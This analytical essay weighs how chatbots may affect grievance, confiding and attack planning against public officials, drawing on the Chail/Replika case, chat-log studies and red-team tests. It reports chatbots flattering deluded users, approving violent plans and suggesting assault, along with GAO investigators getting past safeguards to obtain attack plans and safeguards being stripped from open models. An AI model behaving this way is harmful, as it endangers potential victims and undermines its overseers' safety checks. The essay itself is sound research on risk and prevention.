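The Ohio mother had been uneasy about her son for months before she called anyone. By June there were guns in the bedroom and he had a departure date. Talk of doing "something", as in the dinner case, is less definite. People often talk that way about politics, and a sister who has heard it for years has good reason to think it means nothing. Most families probably wait, as this mother did, for something they can see or a date they can't ignore.

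Relatives may also each know a different part of what is happening. In the dinner case, the sister had heard the talk, while the parents did not know there were guns in their house. Relatives who share what they know might see a pattern that none of them could see alone.

It also matters whom they can tell. The mother first called a cousin who was a deputy, not the FBI. He already trusted her judgement and made the next call for her. The IT staff could report internally, and the agency took the matter to the Secret Service. Neither the mother nor the staff had to decide whether they were dealing with terrorism. A relative who has to call a federal tip line must make something closer to that judgement, alone, about someone they love. Most families don't include a deputy, but a local officer or school counsellor they already know could fill the same role.

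Relatives lose more by reporting than colleagues do. The mother asked for a report to go on record, and her son now faces a conspiracy charge that can carry life imprisonment. Her report may have saved his life and other people's, but the next parent in her position will have read about the charges. If families come to believe that every call ends in a federal indictment, some will try to manage the problem themselves, for instance by hiding the guns. The IT staff had written evidence and no family tie to lose, which probably made their decision easier.

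The dispatcher asked the mother whether her son was suicidal. She said no, although police records mention a history of suicidal thoughts. A parent may find it easier to call about a child's own safety than about a crime, and in this case such a call could have led to the same hospital. Police who want families to call earlier could ask them to report concerns about a relative's own safety.

None of this shows how many relatives notice something and stay silent, since researchers learn of their silence only if an attack follows. Interviews about hypothetical cases help a little, but people may act differently when the person is their own son.

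### What the Capitol Police caseload measures

The most widely quoted figures on threats to American officials come from the U.S. Capitol Police, which protects Congress. Its threat assessment section investigated 14,938 cases in 2025, or about 41 a day, up 58% from 9,474 in 2024, according to *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025* (2026). It investigated 8,613 cases in 2020, 9,625 in 2021, 7,501 in 2022 and 8,008 in 2023.

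A case here is a concerning statement, behaviour or communication directed at members of Congress, their families, their staff or the Capitol buildings. It may be an angry voicemail or a man outside a district office, so the total is not the number of people preparing an attack. One person who writes to ten members could presumably produce several cases. The force's agents consulted on 875 cases, about 6% of the total, with attorneys the force has lent to the Justice Department, but a consultation need not lead to a prosecution. Research covering 1995 to 2015 found fewer than one attack on politicians a year.

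The count also depends on how much effort the force puts into finding threats. In 2024 it opened a centre that takes reports around the clock, and in 2025 it increased its formal agreements with local police departments from roughly 115 to more than 350. Its officials say that outreach to congressional offices has increased reporting. The number of menacing messages may well have grown too, which the force attributes to people's false sense of anonymity online. It is not possible to tell from the total how much each cause contributed.

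The figures are even weaker evidence on the question of AI. They mostly reflect what arrives at the official's own office, where serious attackers seldom announce themselves. They would also rise if software made threatening messages easier to write or find, even if no more people were planning violence. And they cover only Congress, so they would probably leave out the contractor who wrote to the White House, the Albany woman and the dinner gunman.

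The caseload does measure work, because somebody has to decide whether each of the 41 cases a day matters. Time spent on the other cases leaves less for a useful report from a relative. If the number of reports grows faster than the staff who read them, a call like the one from Ohio is more likely to wait until Monday, which in that case would have been the day after the event.

### Which detection points need other people

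AI could remove a chance of detection only where attackers are noticed through their dealings with another person. That clearly describes two of these four cases, since the Albany woman asked a person for know-how and the contractor asked a person for a technical favour. The Ohio man's mother noticed mainly what he owned and where he was going, and nobody suspected the dinner gunman until he reached the guards. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that the risk differs a good deal from one detection point to the next.

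An official's office hears only from people who choose to write to it, so a chatbot would remove this chance to notice an attacker only if the person vented to the chatbot instead. Staff could then lose the early notice of a fixation that letters give them.

Family and friends notice both what a person tells them and what they see for themselves. A chatbot could replace them as confidants, but it would not hide boxes in the bedroom or absences from work. The risk of missing warning signs is greatest when the person lives alone, because friends and relatives then learn little except through conversation. A company that can read the person's chats may notice instead.

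If staff ask an AI assistant their odd questions at home, employers lose a possible warning sign. They can still check searches made on work computers and notice absences and outbursts.

Online contacts and informants can notice an attacker only if he or she looks for other people, so it matters what the attacker wants from them. The June group's alleged plan called for teams of people willing to take part, which advice from software could not have supplied. The Albany woman wanted instruction, which software can in principle supply, although she had also pledged support to the Islamic State and may have wanted to belong to it. AI assistance therefore most threatens informants' ability to notice a plotter who works alone and lacks one skill.

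No seller is publicly reported to have raised the alarm in any of the four cases. The people who recognised purchases as a warning were parents who knew the buyer. An AI agent could place some orders without the buyer speaking to anybody, but these parents would still have seen the items.

Guards at a checkpoint can notice an attacker without talking to him, as long as he turns up in person, so only a machine that could go in his place would threaten this point of detection.

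## Judging the effect on grievance and ideation

People can become angry at an official, and think of hurting him, without a chatbot's help. The question for these two stages is whether talking with a chatbot makes people more or less likely to move from anger to the idea of violence. A chatbot could affect that step through its replies, or by taking the place of a friend who would have objected. The best-documented case involves a monarch, not an elected official, and contains signs of influence in both directions.

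### Jaswant Singh Chail and his AI companion

On Christmas Day 2021 a police protection officer found a masked 19-year-old, Jaswant Singh Chail, with a loaded crossbow in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen, and he dropped the weapon when told to. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act. On 2 December 2021 he had joined Replika, an app on which users create an artificial companion and talk to it, and had created one called Sarai.

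*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives dates and extracts from the messages. On 5 December Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. Sarai answered that it did and that it was impressed. The prosecutor read out this and some of the other replies in court, and Boing Boing's *Man who was ordered by his AI girlfriend to break into Windsor* (2023) quotes them. When Chail wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, Sarai called this "very wise". On 22 December he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him.

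In other replies, Sarai objected to Chail dying. On 11 December he wrote that he would probably die in the attempt, and Sarai answered that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day. Sarai replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that death would unite them.

The headline's word "ordered" is stronger than anything in these extracts. The app seems to have answered each message as warmly as it could, approving of the plan and objecting to its likely result within the same fortnight. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) cites a report of more than 5,000 messages, which would be over 200 a day.

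Replika cannot have given Chail the idea. He told a psychiatrist that a visit to Amritsar in 2018 had made him angry about the massacre there in 1919, and that he formed the plan in early 2021. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow about three weeks before joining Replika. Hilliard concluded that Chail was not psychotic when he formed the plan, that he became psychotic in September at the earliest, and that the illness then built on ideas he already held.

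The app may still have strengthened his resolve. The three psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic, but one from each side thought the chatbot might have encouraged him. Dr Brown, who treated him, thought a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to it. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution instructed, thought its supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions. Chail said that the prospect of joining Sarai after death had been quite a big motive. Visible guards probably deter some attackers who want to survive, but they are less of a deterrent to someone who expects death to reunite him with a partner.

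Hilliard treated the relationship mainly as part of the illness. He found that Chail had the delusion that he was communicating with an angel through the app. He gave weight to this delusion, Chail's sense of mission, and his identification with a *Star Wars* villain. He reduced the sentences somewhat for mental disorder but still held Chail substantially responsible. Chail received nine years' custody, starting in a secure hospital, and a further five years on licence.

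Chail told detectives that he gave up because he remembered Sarai's remark that his purpose was to live. A defendant has obvious reasons to say that he changed his mind, but Hilliard accepted that he had. So the companion probably helped to sustain a suicidal plan for three weeks and then helped to stop it, though it was not designed to do either.

For a threat assessor, the most useful detail may be whom Chail told. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, the chatbot. He told his family he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines, and he sent a video announcing his intention to his sister and about thirty other people only four minutes before he surrendered. He had named his target to the chatbot eight days earlier. It is unclear whether the chatbot took a friend's place, because Chail had hidden the plan for most of a year before he had the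 app and might well have told nobody without it.

### How an agreeable confidant could move someone

Chail came to his chatbot with the idea of an attack already formed. The more common worry is about someone who brings only a grievance, such as the invented man who blames a councillor for the loss of his business. Suppose he starts writing to a chatbot at two in the morning, when his sister is asleep. The conversation includes only his side of the permit dispute.

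Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them more than the facts justify. The reply is therefore likely to accept that the councillor wronged him, and it may put his complaint better than he did. When he returns the next night with the improved version, the chatbot works from what he has written, so each conversation starts from a slightly firmer account of events that nobody has checked.

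Meanwhile he has less need to talk to his sister, because he has already had the relief of telling the story. She would have grown bored with it or pointed out that the councillor was only one vote among many, and either reaction might have done him some good. When he writes that the councillor deserves to be hurt, he tells a system that has agreed with him for weeks, whereas in the original version of the story he told his sister, and she rang the police.

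People use chatbots as confidants. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16% of American adults had used AI for companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. But researchers have little evidence that people with grievances tell their friends less because they tell a chatbot more, or that grievances hardened in this way lead to violence.

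The possible loss of warnings is also limited, since a chatbot can only absorb remarks that an attacker would otherwise have made to people. In the Secret Service's count of attacks on federal facilities and officials, an attacker had communicated his intent in 44% of cases. If chatbots absorbed a quarter of those disclosures, a figure chosen only for illustration, the share would fall to 33%. Most of the warnings would still reach people, and some of the lost ones would be in a company's records.

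### What chat logs contain when people spiral

Moore and colleagues provide the closest look so far at harmful chatbot conversations. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots, and they found many of these people through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, most of them from conversations with GPT-4o, a now outdated OpenAI model. The researchers defined 28 labels for things a user or chatbot might do, such as claiming that the chatbot is conscious. An AI model applied the labels to every message, and the researchers checked a sample of 560 by hand.

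The early steps of the mechanism are easy to find in these logs. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in over a third the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or his ideas. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This correlation doesn't show that the romantic messages prolonged the conversations, because people who are falling in love with a chatbot would presumably keep typing anyway.

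Violence came up rarely. Two researchers read every user message that the AI model had labelled as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed 82 of 133. Only two of the 19 users wrote five or more of these messages, so the results may largely describe those two people.

The chatbots' replies were poor, though it is uncertain how poor. A chart in Moore and colleagues' paper shows that chatbots encouraged the violent thoughts within the next three messages in 33.3% of cases and discouraged violence in 16.7%. The main text gives the rate of encouragement as 17%, but this is probably a slip, since the introduction also gives a third. Both rates also depend on the AI model's labels for the replies. When human readers checked ten replies it had labelled as encouraging violence, a majority agreed with the label on only three. The label for discouraging violence did no better. It seems safe to conclude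 that some replies encouraged violence and many failed to object, but not to quote either percentage as a rate for chatbots in general.

One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed that it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him. Unlike Chail's grievance, which was older than his app, this man's could not have existed without a chatbot. An official who closed or restricted a companion service could conceivably attract the same anger, though none of the 19 cases involved one.

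Two other users felt that they had to tell the authorities about discoveries they believed they had made with a chatbot. Such people may send long, urgent letters to an official's staff. Almost all of them will be harmless, but a dismissive reply could give a deluded person a grievance as well, and a polite reply takes little effort.

The sample cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because everyone in it had suffered harm and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. They also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, the same gap that weakens research on attackers.

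Because real logs are scarce, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues simulated conversations. They took 18 documented cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, three of them involving homicide, and varied the user's age, sex, income and circumstances to produce 2,160 scenarios. Four models then answered messages from simulated users whose condition worsened in stages. A fifth model rated about 140,000 replies and judged that 53% made harm less likely, 37% made it more likely and 10% made no difference.

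These percentages cover six kinds of harm, including addiction and anorexia, so they don't measure how models respond to thoughts of killing. The AI judge saw the scenario but not the earlier conversation, so it could miss that a reply that looked kind by itself was the twentieth in a row to accept a false belief. The simulated users also got worse on a set schedule, so the experiment could not show whether a good reply would have calmed a real person. It does show that models often respond badly when a user gets worse over several messages, and a company could use the same method to find such failures before releasing a model.

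### What persuasion experiments can and cannot tell us

Other research measures how far a chatbot can change people's minds when it tries. As of 2026, the effect is large, at least for an hour or so. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. In text conversations about British policy, AI moved participants' opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. It also raised more than three times as much for charity as the canvassers.

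The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Inaccurate claims also persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart. An angry man who asks a chatbot why an official ruined him could therefore get a long, fluent, wrong answer and believe it.

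Among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Attackers often take months to move from idea to act, so a single conversation is unlikely to influence anyone long enough to lead to an attack. Nightly conversations might, but the experiment did not test them.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone. Eight weeks of this moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation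 moved it by 21.

That result is reassuring about companies that might want to steer their users in secret, but less so about people with grievances. The hidden persuasion had little effect partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of the people it was meant to influence never saw it mentioned. A man obsessed with a councillor would raise the subject himself every night. The chatbot in the experiment also argued against its users, whereas the worry here is about one that agrees with them.

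Even a large shift in opinion is weak evidence about violence, because people can change their minds without changing what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge nearly 15,000 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament. In the second of two experiments, people who had talked with the AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects.

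The gains in signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. If violence worked the same way, a chatbot would be more dangerous to someone who already half-believed in it than to someone who was merely angry. The comparison is loose, because signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, while killing someone means overcoming a moral barrier and probably losing one's freedom or life. The participants were also ordinary adults paid to take part, whereas attackers are a tiny and unusual minority.

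No trial could close this gap, because attackers are too rare and no ethics board would approve the experiment. At the estimated rate of one attacker per thousand extremist sympathisers, a study as large as the one by Velez and colleagues would contain about three future attackers, even if every participant were a sympathiser. A chatbot that doubled the risk would raise that to about six, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

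### The case that chatbots calm people or change little

Terrorism researchers who doubt that AI matters much at this stage point out that people have usually come to violence slowly, influenced by friends, rivals, groups and chance events, and that technology has seldom been the sole cause. The case histories partly support this, since most of the lone actors that Schuurman and colleagues studied had taken in outside encouragement or justification for violence. But a chatbot that agrees with everything could provide that encouragement to someone who has no group.

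The social account may also fit some attackers better than others. *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (Wright, Lane and Shults, 2026) used software to analyse 18 extremist manifestos. Ideological writers tended to describe their group as a family, while those who felt personally wronged tended to see other people as versions of themselves. Only four of the manifestos were by writers who felt personally wronged, so this is a hint at most. But these writers most resemble the typical attacker of an official, and a chatbot that echoes the user would suit them.

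Better evidence for a calming effect comes from research on related problems. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger shift than their own openly persuasive chatbot achieved. Many grievances against officials rest on a false belief about what the official did, so a chatbot that corrected it might remove part of the anger. However, the chatbots in these studies were instructed to argue, whereas a companion app is not, and its user can leave if it becomes disagreeable.

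Chatbots might also help with the despair that often accompanies a grievance. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders more than being on a waiting list did. They add that talking about thoughts of harming others can benefit patients, so a model that ends the conversation at the first mention of violence may miss a chance to help. It would be better for the model to acknowledge the anger while objecting to the violence.

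Even in their sample of harmed users, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of suicidal messages, far more often than they discouraged violence, though they encouraged or enabled self-harm after 9.9%. Companies have worked on suicide for longer than on violence, which may explain the difference. This work also matters for officials' safety, because some attackers want to die. Chail did, and a chatbot that had responded to his wish to die on 11 December by steering him towards a doctor would also have been addressing the attack.

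The known cases must also overrepresent harm, because when a chatbot talks someone out of a violent idea, no court records it and no support group hears of it. Nobody knows how often this happens. Millions of people now confide in chatbots and very few of them attack anyone, which at least rules out a large effect on the average user.

### Rating the stage

The four possible effects differ enough in their evidence to need separate ratings.

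| Possible effect | Evidence | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot hardens an existing grievance | Good that chatbots agree too readily, weak on what follows | Small for most people, perhaps large for isolated or deluded ones | Towards violence |
| A chatbot introduces the idea of violence | Almost none | Probably very small | Towards violence, if it happens |
| A chatbot replaces a human confidant | One suggestive case and plausible reasoning | Small overall, larger for people who live alone | Fewer warnings from friends, more records at companies |
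| A chatbot calms someone or points to help | Trials on conspiracy beliefs and mental health, none on violence | Small to moderate | Away from violence |

The evidence suggests a small effect at this stage, with low confidence even about its direction. A well-run chatbot is probably harmless or mildly helpful for most angry people. For the few who are isolated, suicidal or losing touch with reality, one that tends to agree with them probably makes things worse, and those few matter most to a threat assessor. There is little evidence that chatbots introduce the idea of violence to people who did not already have it. The more likely harm is that someone confides in a chatbot instead of a person they would otherwise have told, which leaves less time to intervene.

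The rating should rise if investigators find a case in which someone with an ordinary complaint and no earlier thoughts of violence first encountered the idea of violence in a chatbot's replies. It should also rise if the share of attackers who tell another person falls while the share who tell a chatbot grows. It should fall if companies publish data showing that most users who expressed violent thoughts later calmed down or accepted help.

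Threat assessment teams could collect some of this evidence in ordinary cases. They already ask whom a subject talks to, and they could also ask whether he talks to a chatbot, what he has told it and whether he will show them the conversation. Most subjects never attack anyone, so they would provide the comparison group that the research lacks.

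## Judging the effect on research and planning

Research and planning are the stages at which AI assistance is easiest to test, because anyone can ask a chatbot for help with an attack and see how it answers, whereas it is hard to tell whether a chatbot hardened someone's grievance. Since late 2025 several organisations have posed as attackers and counted the useful answers, while terrorism researchers have collected real plots in which somebody used a chatbot. This work shows what help chatbots would give and what some attackers asked for. Whether the answers brought any attack closer is a separate question, and most of the disagreement among researchers is about it.

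### What chatbots gave people who posed as attackers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate, and CNN ran the test that comes closest to attacks on officials. In late 2025 their researchers tested ten popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the companion app Replika. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, they posed as 13-year-old boys. They used 18 scenarios based on real types of attack in the United States and Europe, including assassinations of politicians. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* adds that they planted clues to the user's views for the chatbots to pick up.

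About three-quarters of the replies gave usable help. Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* gives 76% for the American accounts, though its writer thought the study limited in scope and statistical rigour. Results varied widely among the ten chatbots. Two helped nearly every time, and ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT under scrutiny as Florida investigates campus shooting* (2026). Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not, and Claude also tried to talk the user out of violence in 76% of its replies. Character.AI, a companion service, encouraged violence in seven cases, including one in which it suggested that the user assault a politician he disliked.

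The category "usable help" is broad enough to include a map of a school campus, which any pupil could find without a chatbot. A map is harmless to nearly everyone who asks for one, and the failure lies in supplying it to a boy who has just hinted that he wants to hurt people there. So the study is better evidence about whether chatbots connect a request with the remarks around it than about how much they taught anyone. That connection also matters to people who protect officials, because a chatbot that misses the hints can't alert anyone to them.

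OpenAI objected to the study's methods. A Google spokesperson said, in a news report carried by LexisNexis, that the researchers had tested an older model that no longer powers Gemini. The spokesperson added that the current model had answered the vast majority of the prompts appropriately, with nothing "actionable" beyond what a library or the open web would supply. Google based this claim on its own review. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer flagship models since the tests, so the percentages describe the chatbots of late 2025 and are weak evidence about today's.

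In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tried to obtain whole attack plans instead of single answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a homemade bomb or an attack on the electricity grid, and tested it once. All four platforms produced plans, each in under 12 hours. GAO judged the plans feasible after doing its own research and surveillance and interviewing experts.

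GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November, acknowledges that the information was not new but says the platforms assembled it in hours, when the work would otherwise take weeks or months. The longer time is the agency's estimate, since the test had no group doing the same work without AI. GAO also notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Neither scenario involved an official, and the trained investigators who ran the test are a poor stand-in for a disorganised man with a grudge. A single run can also show only that something is possible, not how often it happens.

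In every test, the platforms' safeguards refused requests, removed material or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them each time. Suspension had no consequences for the investigators, whereas an employee of the company might read what a real attacker had written and might even call the police. GAO withheld the details, including which platform gave which result, though it shared its findings with the companies when they asked. All four told the agency that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

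Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works against terrorist use of the internet, measured refusals on a larger scale. Its July benchmark put almost 2,500 single questions to 27 models. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that the models refused 57% of the questions outright, and that about a third of the replies (32%, according to DW) gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. If no outright refusal contained any help, about three in four of the other replies did. The models refused far more reliably on the most notorious subjects than on the everyday work of organising an attack, which makes up most of the planning stage.

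The organisation calls its result a floor. It asked its questions in English, did not try again after a refusal, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse it has listed. It is fair to call the result a floor for what a persistent and capable user could get, but it is less clearly one for the typical attacker, who may ask vaguely, misread the answer or never ask at all.

A larger round in October covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. Under this strict standard, a model that gave such an answer to an average of one in 200 dangerous requests would fail a test of 200 requests about 63% of the time. The strictness makes sense where one answer might contribute to many deaths,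 but the result does not mean that three in five models readily help attackers. The failure rate also depends on how many deliberately altered models the testers included.

Those altered models are the most worrying part of the results. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, and some people remove its safeguards and share the copies. In the July test, two such versions complied with 89% and 100% of requests. According to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), one of Meta's models scored 97 out of 100 as published and about three after modification. Meta said that its models undergo safety evaluations and that its policies forbid harmful uses, but neither constrains an altered copy. However, apart from one extremist chatbot, the researchers found no evidence of terrorist or extremist groups using the models they tested.

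### Plots in which someone used a chatbot

The most useful set of real cases comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague. Its *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, and analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part. It covers help with preparing violence and leaves out the much more common use of AI to make propaganda. It begins with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI.

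Three attacks from 2025 give an idea of how varied such use can be.

On New Year's Day a serving special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Investigators found that he had asked ChatGPT for guidance on the attack and on avoiding the police. Given his military background, there is little reason to assume that the chatbot supplied a skill he lacked. OpenAI said at the time that the replies contained information already public on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity.

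In April a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Authorities say he used AI in his planning, and Florida has opened an inquiry into ChatGPT. An inquiry into a company's conduct does not establish that the shooting would have failed or happened later without the chatbot.

The Finnish case, from Pirkkala in May, fits the idea of a shortened path least well. A 16-year-old boy spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan, then stabbed three girls at his school. The chatbot did not make him quick, and it may have slowed him down, because it could always produce another draft and so gave him a reason to keep drafting. He was putting his intentions into writing throughout those months, but nobody who could have stopped him read what he wrote.

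None of these four plots targeted a public official. Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill a head of state, sought approval from his companion app more than information. Attacks on American politicians and judges occurred about once a year in the decades before chatbots, so a list of a dozen plots against all kinds of targets on two continents was unlikely to include many. Anyone applying the list to officials has to extrapolate from school attackers and terrorists, whose victims are mostly easier to reach than a head of government but not much harder to find than a councillor.

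Tech Against Terrorism keeps a longer list of over 30 plots and attacks in which an AI tool gave someone practical help, and it links them to more than 70 deaths. We cannot tell from the death toll how many of those people would have lived if the attackers had not used AI.

Both lists will grow regardless of how much AI helps attackers. If 60% of young adults used a chatbot in a typical month, we would expect roughly 60% of young attackers to have used one too, for homework, job applications and some part of the attack. Police also look for chatbot records more often than they did two years ago, and reporters are more likely to mention them. A rising count would suggest that AI helps attackers only if it rose faster than ordinary use, or if the attackers on the list did things that earlier attackers with similar abilities could not.

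### Why neither kind of evidence measures uplift

Measuring uplift requires knowing how the person would have done with a search engine, a library or a friend. CCDH and GAO did not make that comparison. Tech Against Terrorism did compare its models' replies with web search results, which is an advance, but the searches were automated and nobody acted on the answers. Comparing the text alone can overstate uplift, if the extra information makes no difference to the reader, or miss a large uplift, if the reply contains nothing new but the reader would never have managed to put the pieces together.

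Whether a chatbot's answer contributes to an attack depends on several steps, some of which nobody has measured. Invented numbers can show how much those steps matter. Suppose half of all would-be attackers ask a chatbot for help, and three-quarters of those who ask get a usable reply. Suppose three in ten of those replies contain something the person would not otherwise have found, and in one in ten of those cases the lack of that information had been holding the person back. Multiplying these rates gives about 1.1%, so the chatbot would have moved roughly one would-be attacker in 90 past an obstacle.

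The tests mainly inform the estimate of how often chatbots answer dangerous requests. If every chatbot answered every such request, the result would rise only from 1.1% to 1.5%. If lack of knowledge had been holding back half of the people concerned instead of one in ten, the result would rise to 5.6%. The share held back by lack of knowledge therefore matters far more than the refusal rate. The best evidence on that share comes from pre-AI case histories, in which a lack of information seldom seemed to be the problem. Those histories leave out everyone who gave up, so the true share could be a good deal higher than one in ten. The calculation also ignores other kinds of help, such as encouragement or organizing a confused person's ideas.

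We know the outcome of each plot, but not what would have happened without AI. We cannot rerun the Pirkkala attack without the chatbot, and the twelve plots ICCT describes are too few and too different to match against similar plots that didn't involve AI.

### A study that could measure it

Planning an attack draws on abilities that people also use for harmless things, so researchers could study those abilities with a harmless task, since asking volunteers to plan an attack would be unethical. A trial could ask 400 adults to plan a charity walk through an unfamiliar town, with a budget, a date, permissions to obtain and something that goes wrong halfway through. Everyone could use a search engine and ask other people for help, and half would also have a chatbot. Judges would mark the plans without knowing which group they came from, and the researchers would record the hours each person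 spent, whether they gave up, and how many people they asked for help.

With 200 people in each group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a modest difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers should recruit people who are bad at organising, since the most likely harm is that AI makes up for that weakness. The number of people each participant consults may matter more to protectors than the quality of the plans. If participants with a chatbot asked half as many friends and strangers for help as those without one, that would be the first direct measurement of how much chatbot use reduces the number of witnesses.

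The walk would not trigger any safeguards, so the trial would show what an unrestricted assistant adds. Refusal rates like Tech Against Terrorism's could then indicate, roughly, how much of that help a given model would give a person with violent aims. The volunteers would be calm, paid and free of any grudge, so the trial could not show how anger changes the way people use advice.

Researchers could study this using the files of police threat assessment teams, which hold thousands of closed cases, most of them about people who never attacked anyone. They could compare subjects who had discussed their grievance or plans with a chatbot with those who had not, and record how long each stage lasted, how many people the subject told, how many they asked for help, and how the case ended. Detecting a fall from 44% to 33% in the share who told someone would take about 300 cases in each group. The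 US Capitol Police alone opened almost 15,000 cases last year, so a sample that size is feasible, though many of those files probably contain little beyond a single message. People who confide in chatbots may differ in other ways from those who do not, and the comparison could not fully adjust for that. It would still be far better evidence than a dozen plots. Like GAO, the researchers could publish totals and share the details only with people who need them.

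### The sceptics' argument

Some terrorism researchers think that fears about AI go beyond the evidence. They distinguish between what a tool can do in principle and what a particular person can accomplish with it, given their skills, circumstances and the people around them. A language model might contain a great deal of dangerous knowledge but be of little use to someone who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

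One argument from history is that generative AI will help terrorists most with propaganda. Terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from newspapers to livestreams, but slow to adopt complicated ways of attacking. Attackers have mostly preferred means that are cheap, reliable and close at hand. After 2001, governments prepared for terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and then for cyberattacks on infrastructure, while actual attackers were using knives and vehicles. On this view, AI would speed up research on a place or person that anybody with a laptop could already do from a distance, but it would also introduce errors, because chatbots still make things up.

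The sceptics conclude that AI has so far brought efficiency but no new capability, and they worry that alarm about imagined AI plots takes time away from ordinary ones. Similarly, Subrahmanian (2026) expects in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that AI will lower the barriers to planning, among other things, but will not suddenly transform terrorism.

Their critics draw the opposite conclusion from this history. If attackers like tools that are cheap, simple and already available, then a chatbot is such a tool, and no company can withdraw a modified model running on a home computer. The critics also doubt that the decisive help would come in a single reply, since small corrections and reassurances could add up over a long conversation.

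Newer evidence also weakens the claim that the danger is mostly hypothetical, at least for organised groups. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian group Boko Haram has integrated AI into its combat and daily operations. ICCT describes interviews in which the group's militants told Cambridge University researchers that they "use it a lot". Boko Haram has experienced fighters who can test advice, discard what is wrong and teach others the rest. Someone planning alone has nobody to check the answers, so a group's success with AI is only weak evidence of how much it would help him.

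### Does saving time matter to someone acting alone?

If the sceptics are right that AI brings efficiency, its effect on a lone attacker depends on how much of his path consists of work. For most attackers in the case histories, that share seems small, since they probably spent much of their planning time brooding. In cases where researchers could date the planning, mass shooters planned for 303 days on average, which is too long to have been spent entirely on reading.

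In the earlier illustration, a person with a 2% chance of discovery each week had a 58% chance of being stopped over 43 weeks. If a chatbot saved him three weeks of reading, that chance would fall to 55%. The proportional drop is much larger for someone in a hurry. If a person who would have taken four weeks now takes one, his chance of discovery drops from 8% to 2%, but protectors would probably have missed him in either case.

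Saving time can also increase the number of people who finish planning an attack, which the sceptics' distinction hides. Suppose 100 people want to attack an official, and the plan takes 40 hours of research and organising. Thirty of them would put in the full 40 hours, and another 25 would put in at least ten before giving up. If a tool cut the work to ten hours, 55 people would finish a plan instead of 30. The tool would be a convenience for the 30 who would have finished anyway, but the other 25 would finish only because of it.

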